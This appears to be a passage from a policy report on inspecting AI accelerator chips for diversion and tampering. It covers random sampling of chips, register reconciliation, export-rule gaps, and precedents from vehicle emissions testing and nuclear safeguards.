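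Committing to a list prevents later changes, but it doesn't make the list complete. The draw can't select a chip that the operator left out, so the inspector has to compare the list with a register based on other people's records, such as the manufacturer's sales records. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "chain of custody" in which the last recorded holder is responsible for a missing chip. Belfield thinks random audits of the register would probably reveal diversion, because a data center for the largest training runs needs so many chips.

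An operator might also claim that a requested chip had just left for repair. Baker would require data centers and storage sites to keep chips for a minimum period between receiving and shipping them, so that operators couldn't always make this claim. Failed chips often can't wait that long, but the inventory could include chips in transit or at the supplier. If one of these were drawn, the inspector would collect it there. An operator could still hand over a different chip after a fair draw, so the chip's identity would also need to be checked.

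### When a draw removes a whole tray

The sample sizes so far apply when technicians can remove one accelerator at a time. In rack-scale systems, they may have to pull a tray of four. An inspector who needs about 300 chips might then ask for 75 trays and expect the same 95% chance of finding tampering if it affects 1% of the fleet.

That works if the tampered chips are scattered at random. If the operator has instead altered every chip in 1% of its trays, the chance of detection is only about 53%. The four chips on a tray are then either all tampered with or all clean, so examining more than one of them adds no information. The 300 chips amount to 75 independent draws, and 1 − 0.99⁷⁵ is about 0.53. With eight-GPU boards, 38 boards would supply 304 chips, but the chance of detection would be only 32%.

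The operator chooses how to distribute tampered chips among trays. The inspector should plan for the operator to fill whole trays with them, since it would then have fewer failed trays to withhold.

To get back to 95%, the inspector has to draw 299 trays, which hold 1,196 chips. The number of swaps is the same as when technicians remove single chips, but four times as much hardware is away from the data center. With a two-week hold, the operator would need about 46 spare accelerators instead of 11.

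The laboratory's work doesn't have to grow as much. Examining one randomly chosen chip from each of the 299 trays gives a 95% chance of detection, whether the tampered chips are scattered or fill whole trays. Examining all four chips in each tray would make detection almost certain if the tampered chips are scattered but wouldn't help if they fill whole trays, so the examiner could run the full set of checks on one chip per tray and give the other three a quick look.

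An operator could go further and alter whole racks. This doesn't weaken the sample if the inspector draws each tray separately from the entire fleet, because each draw still has a 1% chance of picking a tampered tray. But an inspector who saved trips by taking four trays from each of 75 racks would be back to a 53% chance of picking at least one.

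## What if a chip never comes back, or a different one is handed over?

A fair draw gives the inspector only a serial number, and the operator still has to produce the chip. The operator might claim that the chip was lost, that technicians scrapped it last year, or that it is still running in another building. It might also send a different chip with the right label. Both problems can also arise with chips that are declared failed, and each replacement that arrives is another chip to track.

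### Lost, scrapped or still in service

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose giving each AI chip a second processor that can prove how the chip has been used, and protecting it with a tamper-resistant enclosure. Countries could then verify that others were following an agreement. But they note that a state might let some chips "go missing" and run them in a secret data center while denying any wrongdoing.

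They suggest two measures that would make such a denial harder. Owners would have to discard failed devices in a way that others can verify, for example by sending them to a trusted facility for destruction. Each device would also log when it was powered on and off, and the owner would have to explain any gaps to an inspector. The log is meant to reveal tampering as well as loss, since an operator may need to power down a chip to open it.

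Aarne and Petrie point out in a footnote that the denial is plausible only if chips go missing at some background rate. Nobody appears to have published that rate for accelerators, so these numbers are invented. Suppose honest operators with 100,000 chips lose an average of 100 a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is 10, and an operator could make another 20 disappear without the year's total looking strange. If honest operators lose an average of only five a year, another 20 would bring the total to 25, which would practically never happen by chance.

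Hidden chips also become easier to detect over time. Over five years, the first operator would have hidden 100 chips on top of an expected 500, an excess of about 4.5 standard deviations. That would be convincing only if the inspector knew the honest rate quite precisely, and rates could differ between operators for innocent reasons.

There is reason to expect that honest owners will lose few chips. Shavit notes that data-center operators buy most of these chips and are well placed to track and report transfers. He proposes updating the register whenever a chip is resold or damaged. If an owner loses a large number of chips, or destroys them beyond recognition, the inspecting body can investigate whether the owner is lying.

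Shavit expects such large losses to be rare and doesn't define "large." An annual limit would be easy to stay under, so the inspector should also keep a running total. The limit should depend on what the rules are meant to prevent. Aarne and Petrie expect that evading rules on AI development would require many compromised devices, while stealing a powerful model from a protected system might require only one. An inspector worried about theft would have to follow up on every missing chip.

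### Accounting for every serial number

The proposals don't set out a week-by-week procedure for finding missing chips. One possibility is to check the register regularly against evidence from the chips. The intervals below are only examples.

1. Every chip in service attests once a week, and the register records the date.
2. If a chip misses two attestations in a row, the operator has 30 days to account for it.
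3. The operator gets the chip to attest again, returns it, or has it destroyed in front of a witness the inspector trusts.
4. If the operator does none of these by the deadline, the register lists the chip as missing and the inspector follows up.

Each claim about a chip needs its own kind of evidence.

| Operator's claim | Evidence that would support it | How the claim could still be false |
|---|---|---|
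| In service | A recent attestation | Another machine is answering with the chip's stolen key |
| Returned | The supplier's own reading of the chip's identity | The box holds a different chip |
| Scrapped | An identity check, then witnessed destruction | The witness sees a different chip destroyed |
| Lost or stolen | A police report or record of an accident | The operator has hidden the chip |

Most chips that stopped attesting would start again before the deadline. The Delta node that failed in November 2024 was working again after about 19 hours. In a fleet of 100,000 chips with 450 replacements a year, about 37 cases would be open at any time if each took the full 30 days. A power cut could stop thousands of chips from attesting at the same time, but they would resume when the power returned.

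A return case should stay open until the supplier confirms that it has the chip, since a shipping label is weak evidence that the chip arrived. Under Belfield's rule, the last recorded holder is responsible for a missing chip. The operator would therefore be responsible for a failed chip until the carrier signed for it, and the carrier would be responsible until the chip reached the supplier.

This procedure makes withholding much harder. Without reconciliation, an operator that kept its failed tampered chips would lose only a few replacements a year. Under reconciliation, it would have to produce each chip that stopped responding or report it missing. The inspector also needs a chance to examine chips before they are destroyed, or the operator could use the scrapping procedure to get rid of the evidence.

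Reconciliation works less well if an operator has extracted a chip's secret key. Another machine could then attest as that chip, and the register would list the missing chip as working. Random return requests would eventually expose this, because the operator would have to produce the physical chip. But if 50 chips in a fleet of 100,000 were missing in this way, 299 random requests would have only a 14% chance of picking one of them.

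Aarne and Petrie suggest that an authority could also try to make missing chips useless by refusing to renew their operating licenses. This would help restore confidence after a genuine loss, but less so if the operator had tampered with the missing chip, because the operator might also have disabled the license check. Licensing would also be hard to apply to chips already sold. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart consider licenses added to current chips through firmware very unlikely to withstand an attack by a state, although cameras and other tamper-evident measures might help.

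Current American rules require far less. Avellar and Grunewald report that the general recordkeeping requirements for exports don't cover inventory logs. Data Center Validated End Users, a group of data centers with advance approval to receive controlled chips, must keep such logs, but they report only twice a year. If a chip disappeared the day after a report, nearly six months could pass before the next report was due.

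### Chips on the shelf

Spare chips are a problem for any rule triggered by a chip's failure to attest. A spare in a storeroom has no power, so it can't attest, and Avellar and Grunewald note that location checks don't work during shipping and warehousing either. At SemiAnalysis's low figure, a fleet of 100,000 would have 2,000 spares. Some may be powered on and able to attest, but if all 2,000 were on shelves, they would outnumber the about 37 failed chips awaiting return by more than 50 to one. Under such a rule, the operator would have to return working spares to the supplier or destroy them.

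The register therefore needs a separate category for spares. The operator would declare where each spare is stored, and someone would power it up every three months so that it could attest. For 2,000 spares in eight-GPU servers, that means about 1,000 server starts a year, or 19 a week. If the spares are already installed in complete servers, technicians would only have to connect the servers and switch them on. The operator would also learn which spares no longer work.

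A cheaper option is to keep the spares in sealed storage and have the inspector open and power up a random sample. If 100 of the 2,000 spares were missing, checking 58 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Spares are easier to inspect than chips in use because taking one away doesn't interrupt any computation, although the operator may want a loaned replacement in case a working chip fails.

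An operator could also tamper with chips in the storeroom, since nobody expects a spare to be running. The power logs that Aarne and Petrie propose would help detect this. A spare's log should show one long gap that matches its time in storage, interrupted only by the scheduled tests, and inspectors should ask about any unexplained start. But the log wouldn't show whether anyone opened the chip while it was off, so inspectors would still need to check the seals and physically examine the chip.

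Inspectors could monitor a storeroom with many spares using a system from nuclear verification that Avellar and Grunewald describe for remote inspections of data centers. Cameras and laser scanners create a virtual boundary around the guarded items and detect unauthorized movement. To fool the system, someone would have to deceive several independent sensors, which is harder than faking a video.

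### What fleet software could contribute

Large operators already monitor their chips for faults, and some of that data could help with reconciliation. Nvidia has announced opt-in software for managing data-center fleets, which Avellar and Grunewald cite when discussing the company's work on location checks. If such software recorded when each GPU last sent data and which errors came before its failure, the supplier could compare that history with the operator's return request. If the software had logged a memory fault but the returned GPU had a burned power circuit, the original GPU might have had two faults, or the operator might have returned a different one.

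Like other logs, this history would be more reliable if the chip signed it and sent it out immediately. Even signed reports would be incomplete under an opt-in system, because the operator could leave some chips unenrolled or stop reporting. A missing report is informative only if the operator must enroll every governed chip and explain any gap in its reports.

### A different chip in the box

The best-known allegation of substitution involves whole servers. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people linked to Super Micro, an American company that builds servers containing Nvidia chips. *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) identifies two of them as a senior vice president who sat on the board and a sales manager in Taiwan. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, reporting for Reuters, describe the third as a contractor. The company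 is not a defendant.

According to the charges, the servers traveled through Taiwan to Southeast Asia, where the conspirators put them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Fortune (2026) reports that they allegedly left thousands of non-working replicas in the warehouse where a Southeast Asian customer was supposed to be storing its purchases. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) adds that the replicas were meant to convince compliance staff that the equipment was still there. Before a Commerce Department check in December 2025, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and reattach them. Prosecutors say surveillance cameras filmed this.

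These are allegations, and they concern smuggling rather than altered chips. But they show that a matching sticker proves little, since anyone who compared the labels with a list of serial numbers would have found the numbers they expected.

Avellar and Grunewald conclude that on-site inspectors should check the credentials of the company's representatives against names submitted beforehand, because one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. They also want inspectors to test whether equipment works and look for signs that someone has moved a label. Since a printed number can be forged, they would use it as a first screening and confirm the chip's identity with a cryptographic attestation from the powered-on chip. They expect similar tricks with return requests, including replicas and genuine chips bearing another chip's number, and would train the receiving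 staff to recognize them.

Turning the equipment on would have exposed non-working replicas in a warehouse. This test is much less effective for chips declared as failed, because they aren't expected to start. An operator that wanted to keep a particular chip could send a different dead one of the same model, labeled as the chip it kept.

Randomly drawn chips are easier to check because they should work, so the laboratory can repeat the attestation each one gave before removal. If 299 chips were drawn each year and a week passed between the two tests, then at Delta's replacement rate only about one chip every 40 years would fail between them. Several chips arriving dead from the same operator would be very hard to explain as ordinary failures.

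Damage in transit is a more plausible excuse. Of the chips that Google sent for detailed analysis, 7% were damaged in transit. At that rate, 21 of the 299 chips drawn each year would arrive damaged, and a few substitutes could easily go unnoticed among them. Better packaging should reduce the damage. An inspector could also witness the first attestation and seal the chip in its box right afterward, which would leave much less opportunity for a swap.

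If a failed chip still responds in part, the laboratory can compare the serial number stored in it with the one marked on it. If the chip is completely dead, the laboratory has to rely on physical evidence. Examiners could compare the chip with photographs and X-rays taken when the supplier first registered it. Small differences in solder or the position of parts might distinguish two chips of the same model, though nobody appears to have measured how reliably this works for accelerators.

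The register can also reveal a swap. Once the supplier has recorded a chip as returned, its serial number shouldn't attest from the operator's data center again. If it does, either the supplier received the wrong chip or somebody has copied the key. An operator that kept the original chip could avoid this check by never letting it attest, but would then have to run it outside the monitored system.

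### Repair shops outside the manufacturer's network

A failed chip that never reaches the supplier may be repaired elsewhere. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a July Reuters report republished by BNN Bloomberg, describes companies in China that repair Nvidia accelerators the United States doesn't allow to be exported there. Two of these companies, both in Shenzhen, said about a dozen small companies offer the service. The two mainly repair H100s, which Washington banned from sale in China in September 2022, before Nvidia had launched them, but they also repair A100s and other chips.

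The Decoder's *Reuters says at least a dozen Shenzhen firms repair banned Nvidia H100* describes two of these firms. One had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years, added AI chips in late 2024, and now services up to 500 a month. It tests them on 256 servers that simulate data-center conditions. The other used to rent out GPUs and now repairs as many as 200 a month, charging about 10% of a chip's original price.

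Owners have good reason to use these shops. Tom's Hardware's *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs* reports that smuggled chips have no warranty, and Techzine's *Illegal Nvidia chips repaired en masse in China* reports that Nvidia can't offer support for them in China. The Techzine article attributes the growing number of failures to years of heavy use.

The two companies' repair figures are surprisingly high, at up to 8,400 chips a year combined. A fleet would need nearly 1.9 million GPUs to produce that many failures at Delta's replacement rate, or about 138,000 at the much higher rate calculated from Meta's interruptions. The shops may be counting minor jobs, seeing the same chips repeatedly or quoting their best month. Old chips in constant use are also likely to fail far more often than Delta's did. Either way, a substantial amount of repair work bypasses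 the manufacturers.

So a broken chip isn't necessarily out of use. An operator could report it as scrapped, have it repaired and put it back to work elsewhere. A recycling company's certificate wouldn't rule this out unless somebody had confirmed that the processor was destroyed. Independent repair also makes it cheaper to withhold tampered chips. At 10% of a chip's price, repairing four or five failed tampered H100s or B200s a year would cost roughly $15,000 to $20,000, if the faults were repairable.

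Independent repair can also be mistaken for tampering, especially if the shop moves a processor to another unit's board. The serial number on the board might then differ from the one inside the processor, even though no one tried to deceive the inspector. The register should therefore track the processor's own identity and treat the board as a replaceable part.

Honest operators whose warranties have expired may depend on independent repair, so banning all of it would be a crude response. They could use registered shops that record each processor on arrival and departure, list the parts they replace and photograph the work. Governed chips would stay in the register during repair, and each would attest again when it came back. These records would not help with smuggled chips like those in Shenzhen, because their owners do not intend to let an American inspector see them.

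### Registering replacements

Each replacement brings another governed chip into the data center. If the old chip's register entry is closed without anyone checking the returned unit, a false return can leave the operator with both chips but only one on record.

Faked returns could add up over time. Suppose an operator replaced 450 chips a year, faked 10% of the returns, and kept the old chips running. It would gain 45 untracked accelerators a year, or 90 in two years. Shavit calculates that slightly fewer, 82 H100s, could supply the computation for a PaLM-sized training run in a year.

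The register should therefore link the two entries. When the supplier ships a replacement, the register would record it as provisional and name the chip it replaces. The replacement would become a normal entry after its first attestation in the rack, and the old entry would stay open until the supplier had identified the returned chip. With advance replacement, the operator would briefly have both chips. If every exchange took 30 days, the fleet would hold about 37 more chips than usual, which is too few to matter as long as each has an entry.

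If the operator has paid to keep failed parts, the old entry should close only after an inspector or trusted witness has seen the chip destroyed.

A returned chip may be refurbished and sent to a new customer, so its register entry should pass from the operator to the supplier and then to the new owner, keeping its repair and inspection history. Exchanging a tray of four GPUs because one has failed means closing four entries and opening four new ones. The supplier might then replace the faulty GPU and send the repaired tray elsewhere with its other three original GPUs. A register that tracked only the tray's number would not show that replacement.

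### Watching the entrances and exits

An operator's inventory is more credible if someone else counts what enters and leaves the building. Scher and Thiergart describe "perimeter and portal continuous monitoring," in which AI chips and other materials pass through a few jointly monitored entry and exit points. They think existing security measures such as fences and cameras would probably suffice if both parties could monitor them. They rate the feasibility as high, estimate it would take less than two years, and cite the START treaty's inspection rules as a precedent.

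Staff would check that each accelerator leaving the site matched an authorized return or a random request, and that each new unit coming in had an entry in the register. A fleet of 100,000 would send out about nine failed chips and six randomly drawn ones a week, and receive as many in return. That makes about 30 crossings a week, or 120 if technicians always exchanged trays of four. Deliveries for a new hall could bring in thousands of chips at once, but staff could check them against the supplier's shipping records.

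Monitoring exits would also make missing chips harder to explain away. If there is no record of a lost chip leaving, it should still be inside, and the inspector can ask to search for it. If it did leave, the record should show when, in which vehicle and who approved the shipment. This could reduce the background rate of real losses, which makes a false claim of loss believable.

Staff at an exit can't switch on every chip, so on their own they would have to rely on labels, as the inspectors in the Super Micro case did. They could seal each box and leave the identity check to the laboratory. For arriving chips, the first attestation in the rack would serve as the identity check.

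Baker suggests that an operator might also hide chips within a site by moving them during an inspection to rooms that inspectors have already checked or don't plan to visit. He would have inspectors examine items leaving the data center or any room they hadn't yet inspected. They would also count the chips in declared server rooms, where extra ones might be "hidden in plain sight," and use cameras to confirm that other areas contained none.

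All this would be expensive to repeat at many small sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with much stricter aims than export control, would reduce the number of sites by moving chips into monitored facilities. Owners would retain ownership of their chips and could still use them for permitted work. Data centers with the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s could stay in place if they could be secured. Clusters with the equivalent of fewer than 1,000 would have to move into shared facilities.

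Electricity use gives a rough check on the number of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing a data center's power consumption with what its declared chips should need, although they warn that this is difficult when a building contains chips of different ages or a lot of other computing equipment. They estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. A thousand undeclared H100s would add 1.3 megawatts, or 1%, which might be noticeable in a very uniform data center. The 45 chips from a year of false returns would add less than 0.05%, which would almost certainly be indistinguishable from normal variation.

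Monitoring the exits and electricity use would not reveal an operator altering a chip that never leaves the building. Scher and Thiergart would probably have inspectors install their own cameras facing the chips to see whether anyone adds, removes or modifies them. Aarne and Petrie would also use tamper-resistant cameras but insist that the video reveal nothing about the computations. The repair room would need a camera too, because technicians there have the tools to open a chip and an ordinary reason to handle one.

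## Who would carry out the checks, and would operators accept them?

The results of the checks are of little use unless the parties trust whoever draws the serial numbers, receives the chips and examines them. For exported chips, Avellar and Grunewald consider giving this job to BIS, the exporter (acting voluntarily or as a condition of its license) or an independent auditor accredited by BIS. An agreement between rival states might need an international body instead. The ratings below are judgments of how well each would find tampering.

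| Possible inspector | Skill | Independence from the operator | Cost | Would a rival state trust it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | High | Low, because the operator is its customer | Low, because many units already come back to it | Probably not |
| Accredited auditor at the repair depot | Moderate, with the manufacturer's help | Moderate, but lower if the operator chooses and pays it | Moderate | Perhaps, if both sides approve the auditor |
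| BIS | Low at present | High | High for an agency of its size | No |
| International body | Low at first | High | High | More likely than the others |

### The manufacturer and its customers

Nvidia knows what an untouched chip looks like inside, and its failure analysis laboratory would need only a few extra steps to check for tampering. But many failed accelerators go first to the company that built the server, and exported chips may also have passed through a distributor and a reseller. A rule that made "the manufacturer" responsible would have to name one of these companies.

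The main problem is that an examiner who reports tampering is accusing a customer, perhaps one about to place a large order. An examiner who works for the seller therefore has a reason to attribute odd solder to an old repair.

American export law could add to this reluctance. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server builders aren't liable for what happens to chips after a resale unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert them. "Red flags" in a transaction create a duty to inquire. These rules concern diversion, not tampering, but an altered location check on a returned chip could plausibly count as a red flag and make the next sale to that customer legally riskier. A manufacturer might therefore prefer not to examine returned chips closely. BIS guidance forbids exporters to "self-blind" by avoiding relevant information, though it is unclear whether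 skipping an optional examination would break that rule.

Server builders receive many of the returns, but they may also have conflicts of interest. One of the defendants in the Super Micro case is a senior vice president of the company.

A government could limit the conflict by giving the manufacturer a fixed list of checks and requiring it to report every result, including inconclusive ones. The government could also add deliberately altered chips to the queue to test the laboratory's honesty and skill. Neither measure would satisfy a rival state. Nvidia is subject to American law, so a Chinese operator would probably expect it to side with Washington, and American officials would be just as unwilling to trust a Chinese chipmaker's findings about Chinese accelerators.

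### Auditors, BIS and an international body

An auditor stationed at the repair depot could photograph each unit on arrival, watch the attestation and choose which chips the laboratory opens. The auditor would still need reference images and some design information from the manufacturer. BIS has no system for accrediting such auditors, although Avellar and Grunewald think one could help the agency keep up with the volume of controlled goods.

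If an operator chose and paid its own auditor, the auditor would have the same reason to be lenient as the manufacturer. The government could instead assign the auditor and pay it from a fee on every governed chip. For example, an annual fee of $10 per chip would raise $1 million a year from a fleet of 100,000. If the auditor examined 450 declared failures and 299 randomly selected chips that year, it would have about $1,300 for each, compared with the $200 that CNAS budgets for a quick look.

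BIS has legal powers that an auditor lacks. It can impose civil penalties on foreign companies by itself, while criminal cases go through the Department of Justice and may require extradition. But BIS's powers mainly concern exports, so checks on chips that never left the United States would probably need a different agency or a new law.

BIS is also short of money. Avellar and Grunewald report that it struggles to carry out its existing checks, largely because of a relatively small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, but they don't expect this to close the gap fully. Embassies that received chips would need secure storage, standard intake procedures and staff trained to identify chips and spot fakes. CNAS estimates annual fixed costs of nearly $11 million. That would be about 2.4% of the requested budget,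 and it would not pay for an X-ray laboratory. BIS is better suited to drawing the serial numbers and punishing violations than to examining the chips.

An international body would have the best claim to neutrality, but states would have to create it and give it access. It would also struggle to find examiners, since many of the people who understand a leading accelerator in detail work for the company that designed it. Rival states could instead carry out the checks themselves. Baker describes several arms treaties under which the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) declared their weapons and inspected each other's. A joint team could examine chips in a similar way, but letting a rival's engineers photograph every layer of an American accelerator might reveal the design that export controls are meant to protect.

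Within one country, or for its exports, dividing the work among several parties seems better than choosing a single inspector. The government would draw the serial numbers, an auditor would receive and seal the chips, and the manufacturer's laboratory would test them while the auditor watched. The auditor, not the manufacturer, would report the result. Between rival countries, a joint team could do the same work at a neutral site and open a chip only if both sides agreed.

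### What operators might object to

The objections below are inferred from arms-control negotiations and from how operators handle repairs. None comes from a public statement by an operator or manufacturer, so it is uncertain how hard companies would press them.

**Data left on the parts (inferred).** Baker expects chip users to worry that verification will expose sensitive data and software to spies and saboteurs. An accelerator's main memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but a returned server may still contain drives, and an accelerator board can have small storage chips for firmware and logs. The operator should remove the drives before returning a server, as Shavit suggests. It shouldn't be allowed to remove or wipe the storage on the accelerator board, which may hold evidence of tampering. The operator would have sent a board it declared as failed to the supplier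 anyway, so the inspector is the only additional party that could see the data. An operator that normally keeps its failed parts has a stronger objection, but it could have the chip examined on site and destroyed in front of a witness.

**Sabotage (inferred).** A healthy chip drawn at random usually goes back into service, and the operator may fear that an inspector has added something to it. The operator's representative could watch the examination and seal the box afterward, and the chip could attest again before rejoining the cluster. These steps would not rule out a skilled attack by a hostile government. An operator facing that threat would want the right to refuse the old chip and keep a replacement from a supplier it trusts.

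**Trade secrets (inferred).** A complete chip register shows how much computing a company has and how fast its hardware fails, which competitors would like to know. The neutral examination site and hashed inventory described earlier would limit what inspectors see and what competitors learn. Data center locations may also be sensitive, but Baker notes that nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities were, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases.

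**Delays (inferred).** Avellar and Grunewald don't think removing working GPUs on request would burden owners much, and they suggest it may cost less than hosting inspectors. That is the view of researchers who favor the idea, not of the companies that would do the work. The best answer to complaints about delays is to provide a spare for every chip removed and set a firm date for the chip's return. With a two-week hold, about 11 chips would be away at any time, and spares for them would cost roughly $360,000 to $490,000 at the H100 and B200 prices given earlier. That is a small sum for a fleet of 100,000 chips, but the government could provide the spares if it wanted to remove the objection.

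**Liability for false alarms (inferred).** This is probably the hardest objection to answer, because an operator wrongly accused of tampering could lose customers or its access to new chips. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a similar problem when a car it tests in use pollutes too much. EPA said in a 2011 filing that manufacturers hear about these tests, may attend them, receive the results and take part in investigating failures. In 2021, EPA still described manufacturers as "involved at every step."

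Chip operators could have the same rights, and the first laboratory's finding could stay confidential until a second one had confirmed it. The earlier illustration had four or five false alarms a year. If the second laboratory wrongly confirmed one in 10 of them, an innocent operator would face a confirmed accusation about once every two years. The extra check would also miss some tampered chips. If the first laboratory caught 90% of them and the second confirmed 90% of those, the overall detection rate would fall from 90% to 81%.

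Foreign operators may also object to handing a valuable chip to an American embassy because the US government could keep it. Their own governments might see the demand as an intrusion, and Baker identified respect for national sovereignty as one of the concerns in nuclear negotiations. A neutral site in the operator's own country would help, but both governments would have to accept the auditor there.

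### What US export rules require for replacement parts

An existing US export rule already requires the old part to be destroyed or returned when a replacement is sent. The license exception RPL, which covers servicing and replacement parts, lets a company export goods without the license it would otherwise need. Its first provision, in eCFR's *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)* (text as of August 13, 2026), allows an exporter to replace a defective or worn part one for one. The old part must be destroyed abroad or promptly returned to the supplier of the replacement, or to a foreign company that the supplier controls.

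License Exception RPL can cover advanced AI chips. BIS's *License Exceptions*, a December 2025 copy of the broader rules, rules out most exceptions for these chips when they are bound for restricted destinations, including China, but still allows RPL. The original chip must have been exported lawfully, so owners of smuggled H100s in Shenzhen cannot use RPL. It is also unavailable if the original license required a separate license for any replacement.

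Whether a replacement counts as a part could depend on which unit is replaced. The eCFR text includes circuit boards with components mounted on them but excludes "major subsystems" made up of several such assemblies. A single accelerator module looks like a part, but a tray with several boards might not count as one. If BIS treated the tray as equipment, separate conditions would apply. These also call for destruction or return of the old unit in many countries, but they don't allow replacement of equipment that has worn out from normal use.

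As an inspection rule, RPL has large gaps:

- Nobody has to examine the old chip. Destroying it abroad satisfies the rule, even if that also destroys evidence of tampering.
- The duty arises only when someone exports a replacement under the exception. An operator that keeps a failed chip and does without a replacement breaks no part of the rule.
- Exporters must certify the destruction or return of the old item only for certain categories, such as military goods and explosives detectors. AI chips aren't among them, although the general recordkeeping rules still apply.

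BIS could close part of the last gap by extending the certification to AI chips and adding their serial numbers. RPL already allows replacement parts only if nobody has violated the conditions of the original export authorization. If BIS also banned tampering in its export licenses, an operator that altered its chips would lose the right to replacements under RPL, but BIS would first have to learn about the tampering.

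Random draws fit the exception less well than repairs do. A healthy chip is neither defective nor worn, so a replacement for it doesn't clearly qualify. Exporters also can't use RPL to stockpile spares abroad, although they can replenish spares authorized with the original export as operators use them in repairs. A reserve of chips for random draws would probably need separate permission.

Sending the examined chip back may be easier. The exception also covers goods sent away for "servicing," which it defines to include inspection and testing. An examination for tampering might fit that definition, but the provision seems written for ordinary maintenance, so BIS would have to confirm that it applies. For some restricted countries other than China, the company shipping the chip back must also be the one that received the original license, which would rule out an independent auditor but not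 the exporter.

### Car emissions as a precedent

American vehicle emissions rules combine evidence from reported faults with tests of vehicles chosen independently of those faults. The proposal for chips uses a similar combination.

Manufacturers file the reports. Under the rule for cars, reprinted by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2025), a manufacturer has 15 working days to report an emission-related defect after finding it in 25 or more vehicles of the same model year. The rule for heavy-duty engines, set out in eCFR's *How do I report emission-related defects?*, treats a warranty claim as a sign of a possible defect and requires manufacturers to review such signs at least every three months. They must investigate once the number of possible defects passes a threshold, and report to the government if the number of actual defects passes a second, lower one. Unusually large shipments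 of a replacement part can also require an investigation.

The same rule deals with selection bias, using the example of a manufacturer that can examine only 75% of the parts replaced under warranty. The manufacturer may extrapolate to the rest, but it has to take steps to prevent bias in the sample and adjust for any that remains. That works if the missing parts are like the ones it has, but the failed chips that an operator holds back may be the ones that were altered.

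Manufacturers test vehicles in use whether or not anyone has reported a fault. According to the eCFR text as of July 2026, the manufacturer or its representative writes to owners in the order of a randomized list. If enough of the tested vehicles exceed the limits by a wide margin, the manufacturer must test at least 10 more. It must also record how many owners declined and why it rejected any vehicle. The manufacturer tests its own products, much as Nvidia might examine its own chips, but it must show that its laboratory's measurements agree with those of EPA's laboratory.

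EPA also runs its own smaller program. EPA's *Private Vehicle Testing* reports that the agency borrows about 150 privately owned vehicles a year, choosing some at random and others because of complaints, new technology or the manufacturer's data.

The comparison with vehicle emissions checks fails on tampering. Under the eCFR rules, a manufacturer may reject a vehicle whose emission controls someone has "obviously tampered" with, and the eCFR rule on defects excludes damage caused by owners' abuse or poor maintenance. These exclusions make sense because the government is checking whether the manufacturer built a good product, and most owners have no stake in the result. A chip inspector suspects the owner, so the sample has to include altered chips. The scheme would also fail if operators could decline to take part, as car owners can.

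The sample sizes and thresholds in the vehicle and engine rules wouldn't suit chips either. Counsel Stack's *Manufacturer in-use verification testing requirements*, which reproduces the text from before an amendment of February 2026, calls for at most four low-mileage and six high-mileage vehicles from even the largest test groups. A random sample of six has a 98% chance of finding a defect present in half of all vehicles, but only a 6% chance of finding tampering that affects 1% of chips. Under the engine rule, a manufacturer of 100,000 smaller engines of one family must investigate only after more than 7,000 possible defects and report only after more than 1,500 actual ones. If the same thresholds applied to 100,000 chips, an operator with 1,000 altered chips would stay below both.

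The structure does carry over. Repairs can trigger an investigation, but random tests continue regardless, and a bad result in a small sample leads to testing a larger one.

### Nuclear safeguards as a precedent

Nuclear safeguards are a long-standing precedent for checking declared inventories. States report how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and international inspectors regularly check those reports through measurements, surveillance and verification of the facility's layout. Baker reports no known major failures for the strongest widely used systems of nuclear verification, which detected the few known attempts at serious violations, although their weaker predecessors missed major ones. This record supports having owners declare their chips and outsiders check the declarations. The case for drawing chips at random rests instead on the statistics given earlier.

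The history also suggests that a chip scheme could start small. Inspectors of nuclear energy programs began with research reactors and later covered every nuclear facility in a state. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. Baker argues that a limited first system would lower the cultural and legal barriers to a stronger one. Examining chips already being returned to a supplier could be a first step because it requires little of operators. However, the early results would not show whether the chips operators kept had been tampered with.

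Baker roughly estimated that inspecting chips to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI development in data centers would directly cost no more than states have accepted for nuclear nonproliferation. But he wrote in 2023 that states would probably tolerate less expense for AI treaties, because they tended to give AI security relatively low priority.

Nuclear and chip inspectors would also be looking for different things. A nuclear inspector can check much of what matters by measuring the declared material, since diverted material would leave a shortage. But an operator could have every declared chip in the right place, with the right serial number, and still have altered some of them. Checking inventories against the register would catch missing chips, but finding tampering would require examining the chips themselves.
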